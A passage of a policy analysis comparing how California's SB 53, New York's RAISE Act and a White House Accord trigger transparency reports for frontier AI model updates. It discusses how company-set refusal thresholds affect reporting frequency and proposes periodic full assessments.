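| SB 53 | New transparency report at update 200 if the company compares with the last reported version | The company may compare only with the previous version | The company describes its own governance |
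| RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | The company may choose a loose rule for what counts as substantial | The company describes its own governance |
| White House Accord | No particular update | Monitoring may find a change without anyone having to block it | Separate bodies check the controls, but needn't approve each update |

The results for update 200 assume that the company measures refusals and applies its own 3% limit. A company that raised the limit to 10% could wait until update 900 to report under the American laws. Whoever sets the limit therefore has considerable power over how often the company has to report.

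Lawmakers could reduce this power by requiring a full assessment every 430 updates, as well as comparison with an anchor version. This would add four assessments in the example's first year. The rule would barely affect a developer making two named releases a year.

New York may be able to do this without passing another law. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, report that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act. This would be harder in California. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, legislators removed the Attorney General's power to revise the law's definitions, so the state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the Legislature.
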